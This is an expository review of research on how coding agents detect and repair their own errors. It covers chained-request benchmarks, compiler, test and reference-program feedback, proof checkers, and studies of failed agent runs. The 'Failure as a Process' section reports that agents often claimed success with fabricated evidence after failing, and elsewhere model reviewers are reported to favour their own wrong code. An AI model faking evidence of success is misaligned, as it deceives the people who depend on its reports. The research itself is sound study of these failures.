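Feedback can also help for a reason unrelated to the failure that triggered it. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a model write programs for a simulated robot arm. After a failure, the system gave the model a short piece of advice matched to that failure, such as to grasp the object before lifting. Starting from 252 failed programs, the model succeeded within five retries 85.3% of the time with this advice and 68.3% without it. But advice chosen for a different failure on the same task (86.1%) and one fixed piece of advice per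 task worked just as well. The model apparently needed better instructions, much as in the writing task that Huang and colleagues examined. However, on a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, the standard advice to grip the centre lowered success from 97.5% to 82.5%.

All of these retries began because someone already knew the previous attempt had failed. An agent working alone usually doesn't know when its attempt has failed, and if it believes the work is finished, it has no reason to try again.

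### Twenty requests without a verdict

BOBA-Bench, released by Cuadron and Gupta in November 2026, measures what happens to current agents in that position. They divided the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Each request corresponds to a change the project's developers made and to tests that failed before the change and passed after it. A language model wrote each request from those tests, which also serve as the hidden tests.

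The agent receives one request at a time, in a fresh conversation, and works on the code left from the previous request. It can run programs and write its own tests, and it submits when it believes the work is done. Hidden tests then grade the submission, but the agent doesn't see the result or know that the requests form a chain. A submission that fails its own request's hidden tests is a miss, or false success. A chain is complete if the final code passes every hidden test.

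Ten agents made eight attempts at every chain. On average, they completed 95% of requests taken one at a time and 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains (67%) and Claude Opus 4.8 the fewest (39%). On a subset of chains, four of the models completed no more with three other harnesses.

The gap between 95% and 51% doesn't by itself show that one mistake makes the next more likely. With a 5% error rate, the earlier formula predicts 36% success over 20 steps. The agents completed 39% of chains without a single miss or broken test, and another 12% went wrong but were sound again by the end. To test whether earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, Cuadron and Gupta had to vary the work that a request built on.

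The first experiment varied who had written the existing code. An agent attempted the same request on either its own earlier code or the developers' code, after both had passed all the hidden tests so far. Across eleven models, the difference ranged from 3.6 points worse on the agent's own code to 0.8 points better, with an average of 1 point worse. Once verified, agent-written code is thus nearly as good to build on as human code. The comparison leaves out the hardest projects, though, because each model had between 40 and 64 projects where it never produced verified code to build on.

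Agents then continued working on top of a miss. The table gives the percentage of next requests that failed their own tests, excluding failures carried over from the miss.

| Code beneath the next request | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code, previous request passed | 3.8 | 4.3 | 9.6 |
| Agent's code, previous request missed | 21.8 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Developers' code, same requests as the row above | 13.1 | 13.5 | 5.6 |
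| Agent's code, miss repaired after a message | 5.7 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Agent's code, miss still there after a message | 22.7 | 28.2 | 25.0 |

The first two rows overstate the damage from a miss, because the requests that follow one tend to be harder. The third row controls for this by using the developers' code. Difficulty accounts for roughly 40–50% of the increase for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and none of it for Kimi K3. The remaining increase is 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3, though the interval for Fable 5 (−2 to 20) includes zero. An unnoticed mistake therefore makes the next request harder to get right.

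The agents rarely found these mistakes later. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again. In 44% of the chains that went wrong, the agent's first failure included breaking something that used to work, usually something it had added for an earlier request in the same chain.

In one project, for example, GPT-5.6 correctly added three decorators (markers that attach extra behaviour to a function) to a command-line library. The next request was to let users combine them. The agent saw in the project's history that the decorators were new, so it concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It redesigned them, and two of the three stopped working when used alone. Its own checks covered only the combined form and passed, but the two hidden tests kept failing for the rest of the chain.

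### What one message changes

Cuadron and Gupta next tested what happened when the agent was told that its attempt had failed. The message said that external verification had failed and that the agent should fix the code to satisfy the previous request. The agent then had one round to make the repair. In some experiments it continued in the conversation where it had done the work, and in others it started a new one. They also tried naming the failing tests, and repeating the message without test names after each failed repair.

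The resulting repair shares differ a good deal because they count different things.

| Message | Conversation | What the share counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fresh | Newly failing tests that pass after the next request | 8–30% (ten models) |
| Bare message | Fresh | Newly failing tests that pass after the next request | 28–60% (ten models) |
| Bare message, once | Continued | Misses repaired | 29–45% (five models) |
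| Failing tests named, once | Continued | Misses repaired | 46% (GPT-5.6), 47% (Kimi K3) |
| Bare message, up to eight times | Continued | Misses repaired | 54% (GPT-5.6), 59% (Kimi K3) |
| Bare message, once | Fresh | Misses repaired | 17% (Opus 5.5), 13% (GPT-6.1) |
| Failing tests named, once | Fresh | Misses repaired | 45% (Opus 5.5), 37% (GPT-6.1) |
| Bare message, up to four times | Fresh | Misses repaired | 29% (Opus 5.5), 14% (GPT-6.1) |

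GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 each repaired about 30% of misses after a single bare message in a continued conversation. Naming the tests once repaired about as many misses as three rounds of the bare message, though in fresh conversations even four rounds repaired fewer than naming the tests once. A single bare message in a fresh conversation repaired a very low share of misses, probably because the agent had lost its record of how it wrote the code and because the sample included old failures that had already survived an earlier repair round.

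Giving the bare message throughout a chain, with a fresh conversation for each repair, raised average completion from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and the interval excluded zero for seven of the ten models. The repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point.

To test whether the interruption, rather than the verdict, had helped, the researchers started agents in a fresh conversation on the same broken code and gave them the next request with no verdict or other message. The fresh start did not help. Compared with continuing the old conversation, failures on the next request rose by 4 points for Fable 5 and hardly changed for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6.

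This result rules out the explanation that agents only needed to clear their context. It doesn't rule out a benefit from the extra round of work, because the agents in the control never went back to the earlier request. A better control would have sent them back to reread it without saying whether anything was wrong. Luo and colleagues found that agents already check nearly all of their work, so one more unprompted look is unlikely to help much, but BOBA-Bench doesn't measure this directly.

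### False rejections and model reviewers

The researchers also sent the message after some correct submissions, and the agents mostly couldn't tell these false rejections from true ones. They nearly always changed the working code. GPT-5.6 resubmitted its code unchanged after only 1.4% of false rejections, and GPT-6 Astra after 0.7%. The changed code still passed about 97% of the time, so an occasional false rejection does little harm.

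However, false rejections add up over 20 requests. On 100 chains in continued conversations, GPT-5.6 completed 44% with no verdicts and 60% with accurate ones. It completed 58% when one in ten correct submissions was rejected, and 47% when half were. The corresponding figures for GPT-6 Astra were 49%, 64%, 64% and 53%. Both agents had many more repair rounds when half of their correct work was rejected, but they kept only a small part of the gain from accurate verdicts. This is good evidence that the gain depends on repair rounds being spent mostly on work that is wrong, and not just on having more rounds.

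False rejections do more harm when the agent no longer has the conversation in which it wrote the code. They led agents to break working tests in 3.5–11.4% of cases in fresh conversations, compared with 1.4–1.7% in continued ones. Claude Opus 5.5 lost its whole gain in fresh conversations when half of its correct submissions were rejected. GPT-5.6 completed 41% of chains with one false rejection in ten, compared with 49% when left alone, although the interval for that difference just reaches zero.

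Few users have hidden tests, and a second model's judgements are too poor to replace them. Reviewers in the same study were only 53% accurate, even though they could use up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of computing time per review. In 94–98% of reviews, they also ran their own tests that exercised the code. Counting only those reviews changed none of the error rates by more than two points. Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in just 19% of matched pairs.

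The three GPT reviewers also accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models', even though nobody told them who had written the code. A model that misreads the request when writing code may misread it the same way when reviewing that code, as with tests that an agent writes for its own code.

### How much weight the benchmark can bear

BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and many of the projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of the project's first chain. The agents also begin each request with no memory of the earlier ones and without the tests that developers would normally have left in the project. When the tests from earlier requests were visible, success on the next request rose by 4–5 points for the two models with clean data. This suggests that the problem would be somewhat smaller in a project that keeps its tests.

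A more serious concern is whether the hidden tests are fair. Language models wrote all the specifications, and although three models from different families had to accept each one, no human has reviewed them yet. When a model re-examined the doubtful failures by running the code, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures, or about one in six, to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. An agent can't discover what such a test requires by reviewing its own work, and a bare rejection gives it little information. Naming the test may reveal the requirement, so some of the advantage of named tests could come from filling gaps in the specification.

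This can't explain most of the results, because another model or another attempt passed 96% of the failed requests when starting from correct code. But it probably makes the agents and the reviewers look somewhat worse than they are. Fixed tests also don't measure whether code is readable or does what a user would have wanted, and they don't detect damage to behaviour that no test covers.

Even with these reservations, the accurate verdict raised completion where a fresh start did not help and reviewers could not have supplied that verdict. Recovery was still far from complete. In continued conversations, 55% to 71% of misses remained after a repair round with the bare message, and more than half remained even when the agent knew which tests had failed.

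## What compilers, tests and tool outputs reveal about an error

In BOBA-Bench, agents in a fresh conversation fixed far more mistakes when they knew which tests had failed than when they knew only that something was wrong. Programming tools usually return this kind of detail. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes compiler feedback that reports only success or failure from feedback that adds a location and a reason. Tools also differ in which errors they can expose and whether the agent has to ask for the information.

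Suppose an online shop asks an agent to rewrite an old pricing function in Python. The old function adds up the goods, subtracts a coupon if the customer has one, and adds 500 cents of postage. Postage is free if any product costs 5,000 cents or more, and an empty basket costs nothing. The shop also wants one new rule, a 10% discount on orders of three or more items. The agent writes this:

```python
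def order_total(lines: list[tuple[int, int]], coupon: int | None) -> int:
    # each line is (price in cents, quantity)
    goods = sum(price * quantity for price, quantity in lines)
    if len(lines) >= 3:
        goods = goods * 9 // 10
    goods = goods - coupon
    dearest = max(price for price, _ in lines)
    postage = 0 if dearest > 5000 else 500
    return goods + postage
```

The function has three bugs. It subtracts a coupon even when there is none, it looks for the most expensive product in an empty basket, and it charges postage on a product that costs exactly 5,000 cents. The agent has also misread the new rule. Its code counts order lines instead of items, so a customer who buys three identical mugs doesn't get the discount the shop intended.

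| Check | What goes in | What comes back | What it can expose | What it misses | How it reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser, linter | Source text | Line and broken rule | Bad syntax, undefined names, suspicious patterns | Wrong results | On request, or after each edit if the harness runs it |
| Type checker | Source text with types | Line and conflicting types | A value of the wrong kind | A wrong value of the right kind | On request, or after each edit if the harness runs it |
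| Compiler | Source text and libraries | A program, or errors with lines and reasons | Type errors, missing imports and definitions | Wrong logic | When the agent builds the program |
| Runtime exception | A program and one input | Kind of error, line, chain of calls | Operations that cannot proceed on that input | Wrong results, code that did not run | Unasked, once the program runs |
| Exit code | A finished command | A number | Whether the command reported failure | Location, reason, ignored errors | Usually with each command |
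| Existing test suite | Inputs and expected results | Failing tests, often with expected and actual values | Wrong results on those inputs | Anything untested | On request |
| Reference program | The same inputs for two programs | Inputs where the outputs differ | Any difference in the compared outputs | Faults that both share, new behaviour | On request, often after extra setup |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof | The faulty step and the reason | Any gap in the proof | A statement that does not match the request | On request |

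### Checks that read the code

The parser, which works out the structure of the source text, accepts this function because it is valid Python, and a linter reports no problems. The type checker catches the coupon bug. The annotation `int | None` allows for a missing coupon, so it reports the line where the function might try to subtract `None` from a number.

The agent gets this warning only because it wrote the annotation. Without the annotation, Python would raise an exception the first time a customer ordered without a coupon. When an error appears also depends on the language. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, point out that an undeclared variable stops a program from compiling in a compiled language but may cause an error only at run time in an interpreted one. They classified the errors in 86,726 programs, written by seven mostly older models, that either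 failed to compile or crashed. With the basic prompt, missing imports made up 57% of the compilation errors in C++, and type mismatches made up 43% of those in both Java and Rust.

About 94% of the compilation errors in generated TypeScript are type errors and 6% are pure syntax errors, according to figures cited in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026). Code that passes a type checker can still compute the wrong thing. In the same paper, allowing the model to write only type-correct code produced fewer working programs than letting it write freely and type-checking the finished program.

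Agents have to request most of these checks, but some harnesses run them automatically. The one described in *openJiuwen* (2026) uses a language server, the kind of program that underlines errors in a code editor, and passes new diagnostics to the agent after each relevant edit. The agent still has to ask the server where the code defines or uses a function. The automatic diagnostics cover only problems the server can detect without running the program.

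When agents have to request compiler checks themselves, they often submit code with compiler errors. *Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on C, C++ and TypeScript tasks. Of the attempts that produced a final patch, 24–37% introduced a compiler error at some point, and 30–74% of those still had one at the end. In 17–38% of the attempts that ended with errors, the agent had broken at least one file and never compiled it afterwards. In the rest, it had compiled the broken files and still submitted them, so skipped checks explain only part of the problem.

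Du and colleagues' system compiles the code while the model is still writing it, and when an error appears, the model starts again from a slightly earlier point. This raised the compilation rate by up to 13% and the test pass rate by up to 11%. The system combines early warnings with automatic local repairs, so the gains don't show how much the warnings alone contributed. Immediate checks can also be premature, because a change that spans several files may not compile until the agent has edited the last one. The system therefore lets some errors stand for a while.

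### Checks that run the code

After fixing the coupon bug, the agent runs the shop's existing tests. One of them uses an empty basket, so the function looks for the highest price in an empty list and Python raises an exception. The type checker could not have exposed this bug, because an empty list of order lines has the same type as a non-empty one.

An exception gives the line where the program stopped, which in this case is also the line with the bug. In larger systems, the symptom can appear far from its cause. In *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write a small operating system and the compiler, assembler and linker that build it. The assembler encoded one instruction wrongly, so the machine read two pieces of data from disk at a time instead of one. The first visible symptom was a corrupted file system.

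An exit code, the number a command returns when it ends, carries the least information of these signals. By convention, zero means success. The code can also come from the wrong command. If an agent pipes its test output through `tail` to shorten it, the shell normally returns the exit code of `tail`, which is zero even when the tests fail. Something similar happened in TinyMonOS, where some of the agent's verification commands printed "IDENTICAL" after an earlier step had failed. The agent noticed because an error message appeared directly above the success line. It then reran the steps separately and printed each one's exit code.

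Many errors cause neither an exception nor a failing exit code. Of the 113 defects the agent found and fixed in TinyMonOS, 45 produced no error message. For example, the compiler confused the backspace character with the letter b, so every typed b acted as a backspace. Nothing crashed, but when a test input `build`, the machine echoed `uild`. Monperrus concludes that a test has to compare the actual output with the expected output, because a test that only waits for an error message will miss such defects.

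Building the system exposed 40 of the 113 defects, mostly because the agent's own compiler rejected valid code. Small test programs exposed 11, and tests that booted the whole machine exposed 18. The agent found 34 by reading its own code, typically while investigating a nearby failure, so even these discoveries often began with an external signal. It found the other 10 by running the system by hand or looking at screenshots. These counts come from one project by one model, and language models labelled the defects, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

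Even a test that compares outputs can miss an error if the same faulty code both produces the data and reads it back. The TinyMonOS compiler miscalculated positions in arrays, but the test wrote and read its array with the same wrong formula, so the errors cancelled out. The defect appeared only when a program read an array that the Linux kernel had written.

A failing test usually returns more detail than an exit code, often including the expected and actual values. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) found a modest benefit from this detail in an experiment that gave two models, both old by now, one attempt to repair each broken Python program in a set.

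| Feedback | GPT-4o, % repaired | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, % repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the failed tests | 60.4 | 66.6 |
| Only a generic request to repair the code | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Linter report | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Comments from a model playing a human reviewer | 50.2 | 56.0 |

The linter report did worse than the generic request, perhaps because linters often report patterns unrelated to the fault. In a smaller Java experiment, test output and the generic request did not differ significantly.

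### Comparison with a reference program

The shop's tests won't catch the postage bug if they use products that cost 2,000 and 8,000 cents. Comparing the new function with the old one can expose it. For orders of one or two items, where the new discount cannot apply, both should return the same total. But for a single product at exactly 5,000 cents, the old function returns 5,000 and the new one returns 5,500.

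A reference program supplies the expected result for any input, so nobody has to work it out beforehand. The agent still has to choose the inputs. Random prices would rarely be exactly 5,000, so the agent should also try values at and around each threshold.

A reference can also help to locate a fault. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes such a case at the AI company Anthropic, where sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on a new C compiler. While they were working through a suite of hundreds of independent tests, each agent could pick a different failing test. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is a single large task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes.

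Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler that served as the reference. A new test harness worked as follows:

1. GCC compiled a random selection of the kernel's files, which made up most of the kernel. Claude's compiler compiled the rest.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled.
3. If the kernel broke, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again, to narrow the fault down further.

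If a single file is at fault and each trial rules out half of the remaining files, ten trials can find it among about 1,000. The agents could now work on different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took another search. The method uses results from the whole kernel to locate the file that was compiled incorrectly, but it doesn't explain what the compiler did wrong there.

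The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker. Carlini reports that new features and fixes frequently broke existing functionality.

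Despite the 99% pass rate, the compiler still miscompiled some programs, meaning that it reported no error but produced code that behaved wrongly. Others had already reported that it miscompiled 14 of 101 random C programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr (2026) tested it with the same two generators, shrank the failing programs to a few lines each, and gave them to another agent, OpenAI's Codex, with GCC and LLVM as reference compilers. After Codex had fixed 11 bugs, about 200,000 random programs from each generator exposed no further miscompilations.

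Codex made one serious mistake, on a test program with undefined behaviour. The C standard doesn't specify a result for such a program, so two correct compilers may produce different results, and a difference from the reference is not evidence of a bug.

A comparison also reveals a difference only if the tested inputs trigger it and the examined outputs show it. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) re-tested 11 systems that use language models to translate C programs into Rust. All 11 had released faulty translations, with 160 defects in total. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations, and for 81 of these the check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposed the defect. For example, one translation of the Unix command `tail` printed the last three lines of a file when the user asked for the last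 three bytes, and still passed its tests.

When a program is used as the reference, its mistakes are treated as correct. In one of Hassnain's cases, the Rust translation was right and the original C was wrong, but the difference still counted as a defect because the C program was the reference.

A compiler can be checked without an expected output or a second compiler by having it compile itself. In TinyMonOS, the new build tools compiled their own source code, and the resulting tools compiled it again. The two generations were identical byte for byte. However, the tools could pass this check and still mistranslate something that appears only in the operating system's code, so the agent also had to boot the machine.

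### Proofs and misread requests

A proof checker such as Coq verifies that every step of a formal proof follows. Luo and colleagues reproduce a short example in which an agent had to complete a Coq proof that $n + m = m + n$. The first attempt failed, and Coq returned the line of the faulty step and two expressions that it could not match, one of which had an extra "+ 0". The agent concluded from this that it had applied an equation in the wrong direction. It replaced the step, and Coq accepted the proof.

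A proof could cover every possible order for the pricing function, including a product at exactly 5,000 cents. But someone first has to write the shop's rules as a formal statement. If the agent writes "three lines" where the shop meant three units, the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong rule. A formal check can also pass without testing anything. Hassnain found 21 faulty translations that a verification tool had approved because it never reached the step that compared the two programs.

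The misread discount therefore passes every check in the table. The code is valid, its types are consistent and it doesn't crash. The existing tests and the old function predate the discount, and any test the agent writes will contain the same misreading of the rule. To expose the mistake, the agent needs more information about what the shop wanted. A single example in the request, such as the price of three identical mugs, would have been enough.

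Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents with Environment Interaction*, describe this limit mathematically. They divide the quality of a solution into a part that the agent can observe by running code and a hidden part, which is how well the solution matches what the user meant. Let $\Delta$ be the expected loss that would remain even if the agent knew the observable part perfectly. Over $T$ rounds of feedback, the expected total loss is at most

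$$\beta\sqrt{C\,T\,\gamma_T} + T\Delta,$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\beta$ depends on the number of possible solutions, and $\gamma_T$ measures how much information $T$ observations can provide. If $\gamma_T$ grows slowly, the first term divided by $T$ shrinks towards zero as the rounds accumulate, which leaves an average loss of $\Delta$ per round. More test runs cannot reduce $\Delta$, because they provide no information about the user's intention. The derivation treats the model as an approximation of an ideal learner and makes simplifying statistical assumptions, so it is better as an explanation than as a source of predictions.

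The experiments in the same paper fit this account. The model Qwen3-235B received ten rounds of feedback, either from the tests used to grade it or from tests it had written.

| Tasks | Feedback from grading tests, % solved | Feedback from own tests, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that use many libraries | 64 | 33 |
| Quantum programming | 72 | 56 |
| LeetCode puzzles | 72 | 72 |

The LeetCode descriptions typically include example inputs and outputs, which leave less room for misreading. When Menet and colleagues added a description of the tests to the quantum tasks, with examples where possible, the gain from feedback on the model's own tests rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percentage points. Ambiguity probably isn't the only reason for the gap in the first row, because the model also struggled to write code that passed its own tests on the quantum tasks.

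### How far agents can rely on their own checks

An agent working alone has to decide which checks to run and what to run them on. The September 2026 study by Luo and colleagues, who replayed and graded first complete solutions, shows how well ten agents did this. Each agent attempted 89 command-line tasks three times, which gave 2,669 trajectories to analyse. Three language models located the first complete solution in each trajectory and classified the first round of checks on it, up to the first repair, as exposing an error, passing, or giving no usable result.

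The replay worked for 98% of the solutions submitted. The labels are less certain, since the three models' labels were fully correct in 77–87% of cases on 20 trajectories that people had reviewed.

The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time, although the harness didn't tell them to. The table gives the other results as percentages.

| Agent | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Error reports correct | Passes correct | Detected errors repaired | Final result correct |
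|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 70 | 99 | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20 | 72 | 96 | 44 | 25 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21 | 66 | 96 | 42 | 33 | 46 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25 | 63 | 95 | 45 | 36 | 48 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25 | 71 | 95 | 51 | 31 | 45 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32 | 63 | 93 | 54 | 55 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 | 49 | 89 | 56 | 68 | 77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 | 54 | 92 | 63 | 76 | 79 |
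| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 50 | 87 | 64 | 75 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 58 | 85 | 67 | 71 | 78 |
| Average | 32 | 61 | 93 | 52 | 49 | 57 |

Under the labelling rules, an error counted as detected if a check's output contradicted a requirement, even if the agent overlooked the contradiction, so some of the unrepaired errors may be ones the agent never noticed. A narrow check also counted as a pass, so confirming that a file existed was enough.

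An error report was strong evidence that a solution was wrong, partly because the agents' checks seldom rejected correct solutions and partly because most first solutions were wrong. At the average rates, about 680 of every 1,000 first solutions are wrong, and the checks expose an error in 418 of them. The checks also reject about 30 of the 320 correct solutions, so about 93% of error reports are right. About 290 correct solutions and 260 wrong ones pass, so a solution that passes is correct only slightly more than half the time.

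These figures would be very different for an agent that usually succeeds on its first attempt. If 900 of the 1,000 solutions were correct and the checks were equally good, about 95% of the passes would be right, but only about 40% of the error reports would be. Such an agent should consider whether the check is wrong before it changes the work. In the table, the share of error reports that are correct already falls from 99% for the weakest agent to 85% for Claude Opus 4.8.

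A pass is weaker evidence that a solution is correct than an error report is that it is wrong, regardless of how often the first solution is correct. In this study, wrong solutions were six or seven times as likely as correct ones to produce an error report, but correct solutions were only about 2.4 times as likely as wrong ones to pass. One broken requirement makes a solution wrong, and a pass covers only the requirements that the agent checked.

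The four agents with the best first solutions detected 49–58% of their wrong solutions, compared with 63–72% for the other six. Perhaps stronger agents avoid the obvious errors and are left with subtle ones, including misread requests, but the study did not test this.

The detection and repair rates also leave out part of the recovery, because they cover only errors that the first round of checks exposed. Average accuracy rose by 25 percentage points between the first solution and the final result. Multiplying the rates for each agent shows that repairs of errors exposed in the first round account for only about 18 of these points. The rest must have come from wrong solutions in which the first checks exposed no errors. Either the agent corrected these solutions later, or it was still building them when the labelling models marked them complete.

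Final accuracy and repair rate had a correlation of 0.98 across the ten agents. Some of this is automatic, since every repaired error adds to final accuracy, and a more capable model is likely to do better on both measures. Still, the four agents with the highest final accuracy had the lowest detection rates, so their lead came from better first solutions and more successful repairs.

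## From a failed check to a working repair

Luo and colleagues tested ten agents, which repaired between 24% and 76% of the errors their checks had exposed. A signal alone is therefore often not enough. The agent has to notice it, read it correctly and trace the symptom to a cause that may lie many steps back. It then has to change the right thing, rerun the check and stop.

### How long an error stays repairable

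In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 1,794 recorded runs of command-line agents, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. The runs cover 89 tasks, seven models and three harnesses. Most of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and the combinations of model and harness solved 19–45% of the tasks. A language model drafted labels for each run, then human annotators reviewed the run and decided the final labels. The annotators marked three points in every failed run.

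| Point in a failed run | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The wrong step that determined the failure, not necessarily the first error | 7 |
| Loss of recoverability | The point after which the agent never got back on course | about 12 |
| First visible sign | The first output showing that something was wrong | about 16 |

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error usually happened early, and its first sign often appeared too late. Agents had less time for a repair than the table suggests. The decisive error left no steps for recovery in 39% of failed runs, and the median was one step. In a minority of runs (239), it left more than ten.

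In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2 it ran a command that searched for the repository and changed into its directory. The search probably found nothing, in which case the command leaves the agent in its current directory and prints no message. A successful change of directory prints nothing either, so the agent assumed it was in the repository. By step 6 it had decided to build the site in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when Git failed to record the files because they weren't in a repository. Printing the current directory after step 2 would have exposed the error.

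Zhao and colleagues count this run as unrecoverable from step 6, though at step 23 the agent could presumably still have moved the finished pages into the repository. They acknowledge that "unrecoverable" means only that the agent did not recover. A more capable agent might have recovered from many of the same errors, so the second median reflects the abilities of these agents as much as the nature of the errors.

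They also tested whether another model could catch such failures as they happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run and judged whether the agent had already passed the point of no recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of these cases when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before recovery became impossible. The requirements helped most when the agent had neglected one of them, raising the share caught from 3% to 22%.

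### Wrong assumptions and misread messages

The annotators also assigned a cause to each decisive error.

| Cause of the decisive error | % of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7 |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0 |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9 |
| Carrying out a reasonable plan incorrectly | 8.8 |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8 |
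| Misreading output or an error message | 4.4 |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1 |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7 |
| Other | 0.6 |

In 58% of the failed runs, the agent had access to the information it needed but overlooked, forgot or misinterpreted it. For example, a Gemini agent had to create a shared directory at `/srv/shared`. It tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got the error "sudo: not found". This error means only that the program isn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the directory in its home folder instead. The final output shows that this was the administrator account's home folder, so the agent had needed no extra rights. The agent then checked the access rules on the wrong directory and found them correct.

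Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). The agent responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs, but it responded before recovery was lost in only 37% of failed runs. Part of this gap comes from the study's counting method, since late responses in failed runs don't count and the first sign often appeared late. The gap is still large, and it fits the finding that the presence of errors doesn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones, since 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error.

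An older study of agents fixing GitHub issues supports the same conclusion. *Unveiling Pitfalls* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2025) examined 3,977 runs by eight agents from late 2024 and early 2025. The agents solved 54.6% of tasks when they had run into a Python error and 54.4% when they hadn't. They solved 22.6% when a run had more than 20 errors, though harder tasks presumably produce more errors.

Agents sometimes hit the same error again within a run after seeing it. This happened in 14% of cases for missing modules, 34% for syntax errors, and 58% for violations of a database's integrity rules with one common library. A missing-module message names the module to install, whereas a database violation may come from data the agent wrote much earlier.

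Once a run in the *Failure as a Process* study had become unrecoverable, most agents kept working.

| What the agent mostly did next | % of failed runs | % of wasted steps | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28 | 15 | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24 | 39 | 21 |
| Stopped or admitted failure | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15 | 29 | 17 |
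| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Agents wasted the most steps when they repaired the wrong problem. They had noticed an error but misdiagnosed it, and each further repair was plausible given that diagnosis.

Fabricated success appeared in 26% of all failed runs. This is more than the last row shows because it includes runs where the agent mostly did something else. In 84% of these runs, the fabrication began when recovery was lost or later, so it was usually a reaction to failure rather than the cause. An agent's claim of success is therefore least trustworthy at the end of a long, troubled run.

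### Finding the cause

Finding the step that caused a failure is hard even with the full record of the run. In *FALAT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 identified the exact step in 38.8% of failures in one collection of runs and 18.9% in another. A method that followed the dependencies between steps raised these rates to 46.0% and 29.1%.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) showed early on how much a better diagnosis helps. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, they had models write short Python programs, run them against tests, explain each failure and attempt a repair. They compared this with using the same budget to write entirely new programs, because a model allowed to write 20 programs will sometimes succeed by luck.

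Measured this way, the gains were small. GPT-4 solved 5% more problems when it wrote ten first drafts and repaired each once than when it wrote 20 independent programs. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it solved 3% fewer than with the same number of independent programs. A poor draft apparently stays hard to fix however often the model tries, and writing more drafts makes it more likely that one is nearly right.

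Weaker models repaired more programs when a stronger model explained the failures. To see whether GPT-4 was also limited by its own explanations, the researchers recruited 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 of its failed programs. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs for each explanation. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed.

| Source of the explanation | Introductory | Interview level | Competition level | All |
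|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 33.3 |
| Human programmers | 62.2 | 45.7 | 14.7 | 52.6 |

The same model wrote the repairs in both rows, so the difference comes from the diagnosis. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers'. The programmers sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Even with the programmers' explanations, about half of the repairs failed, and on competition problems most failed.

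Olausson and colleagues used models that are now very old, and their doubts about repair by weaker models no longer hold. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on similar short problems, and all of them improved with repair, including one with only 8 billion parameters. Two rounds of repair achieved 76–95% of the gain from four rounds.

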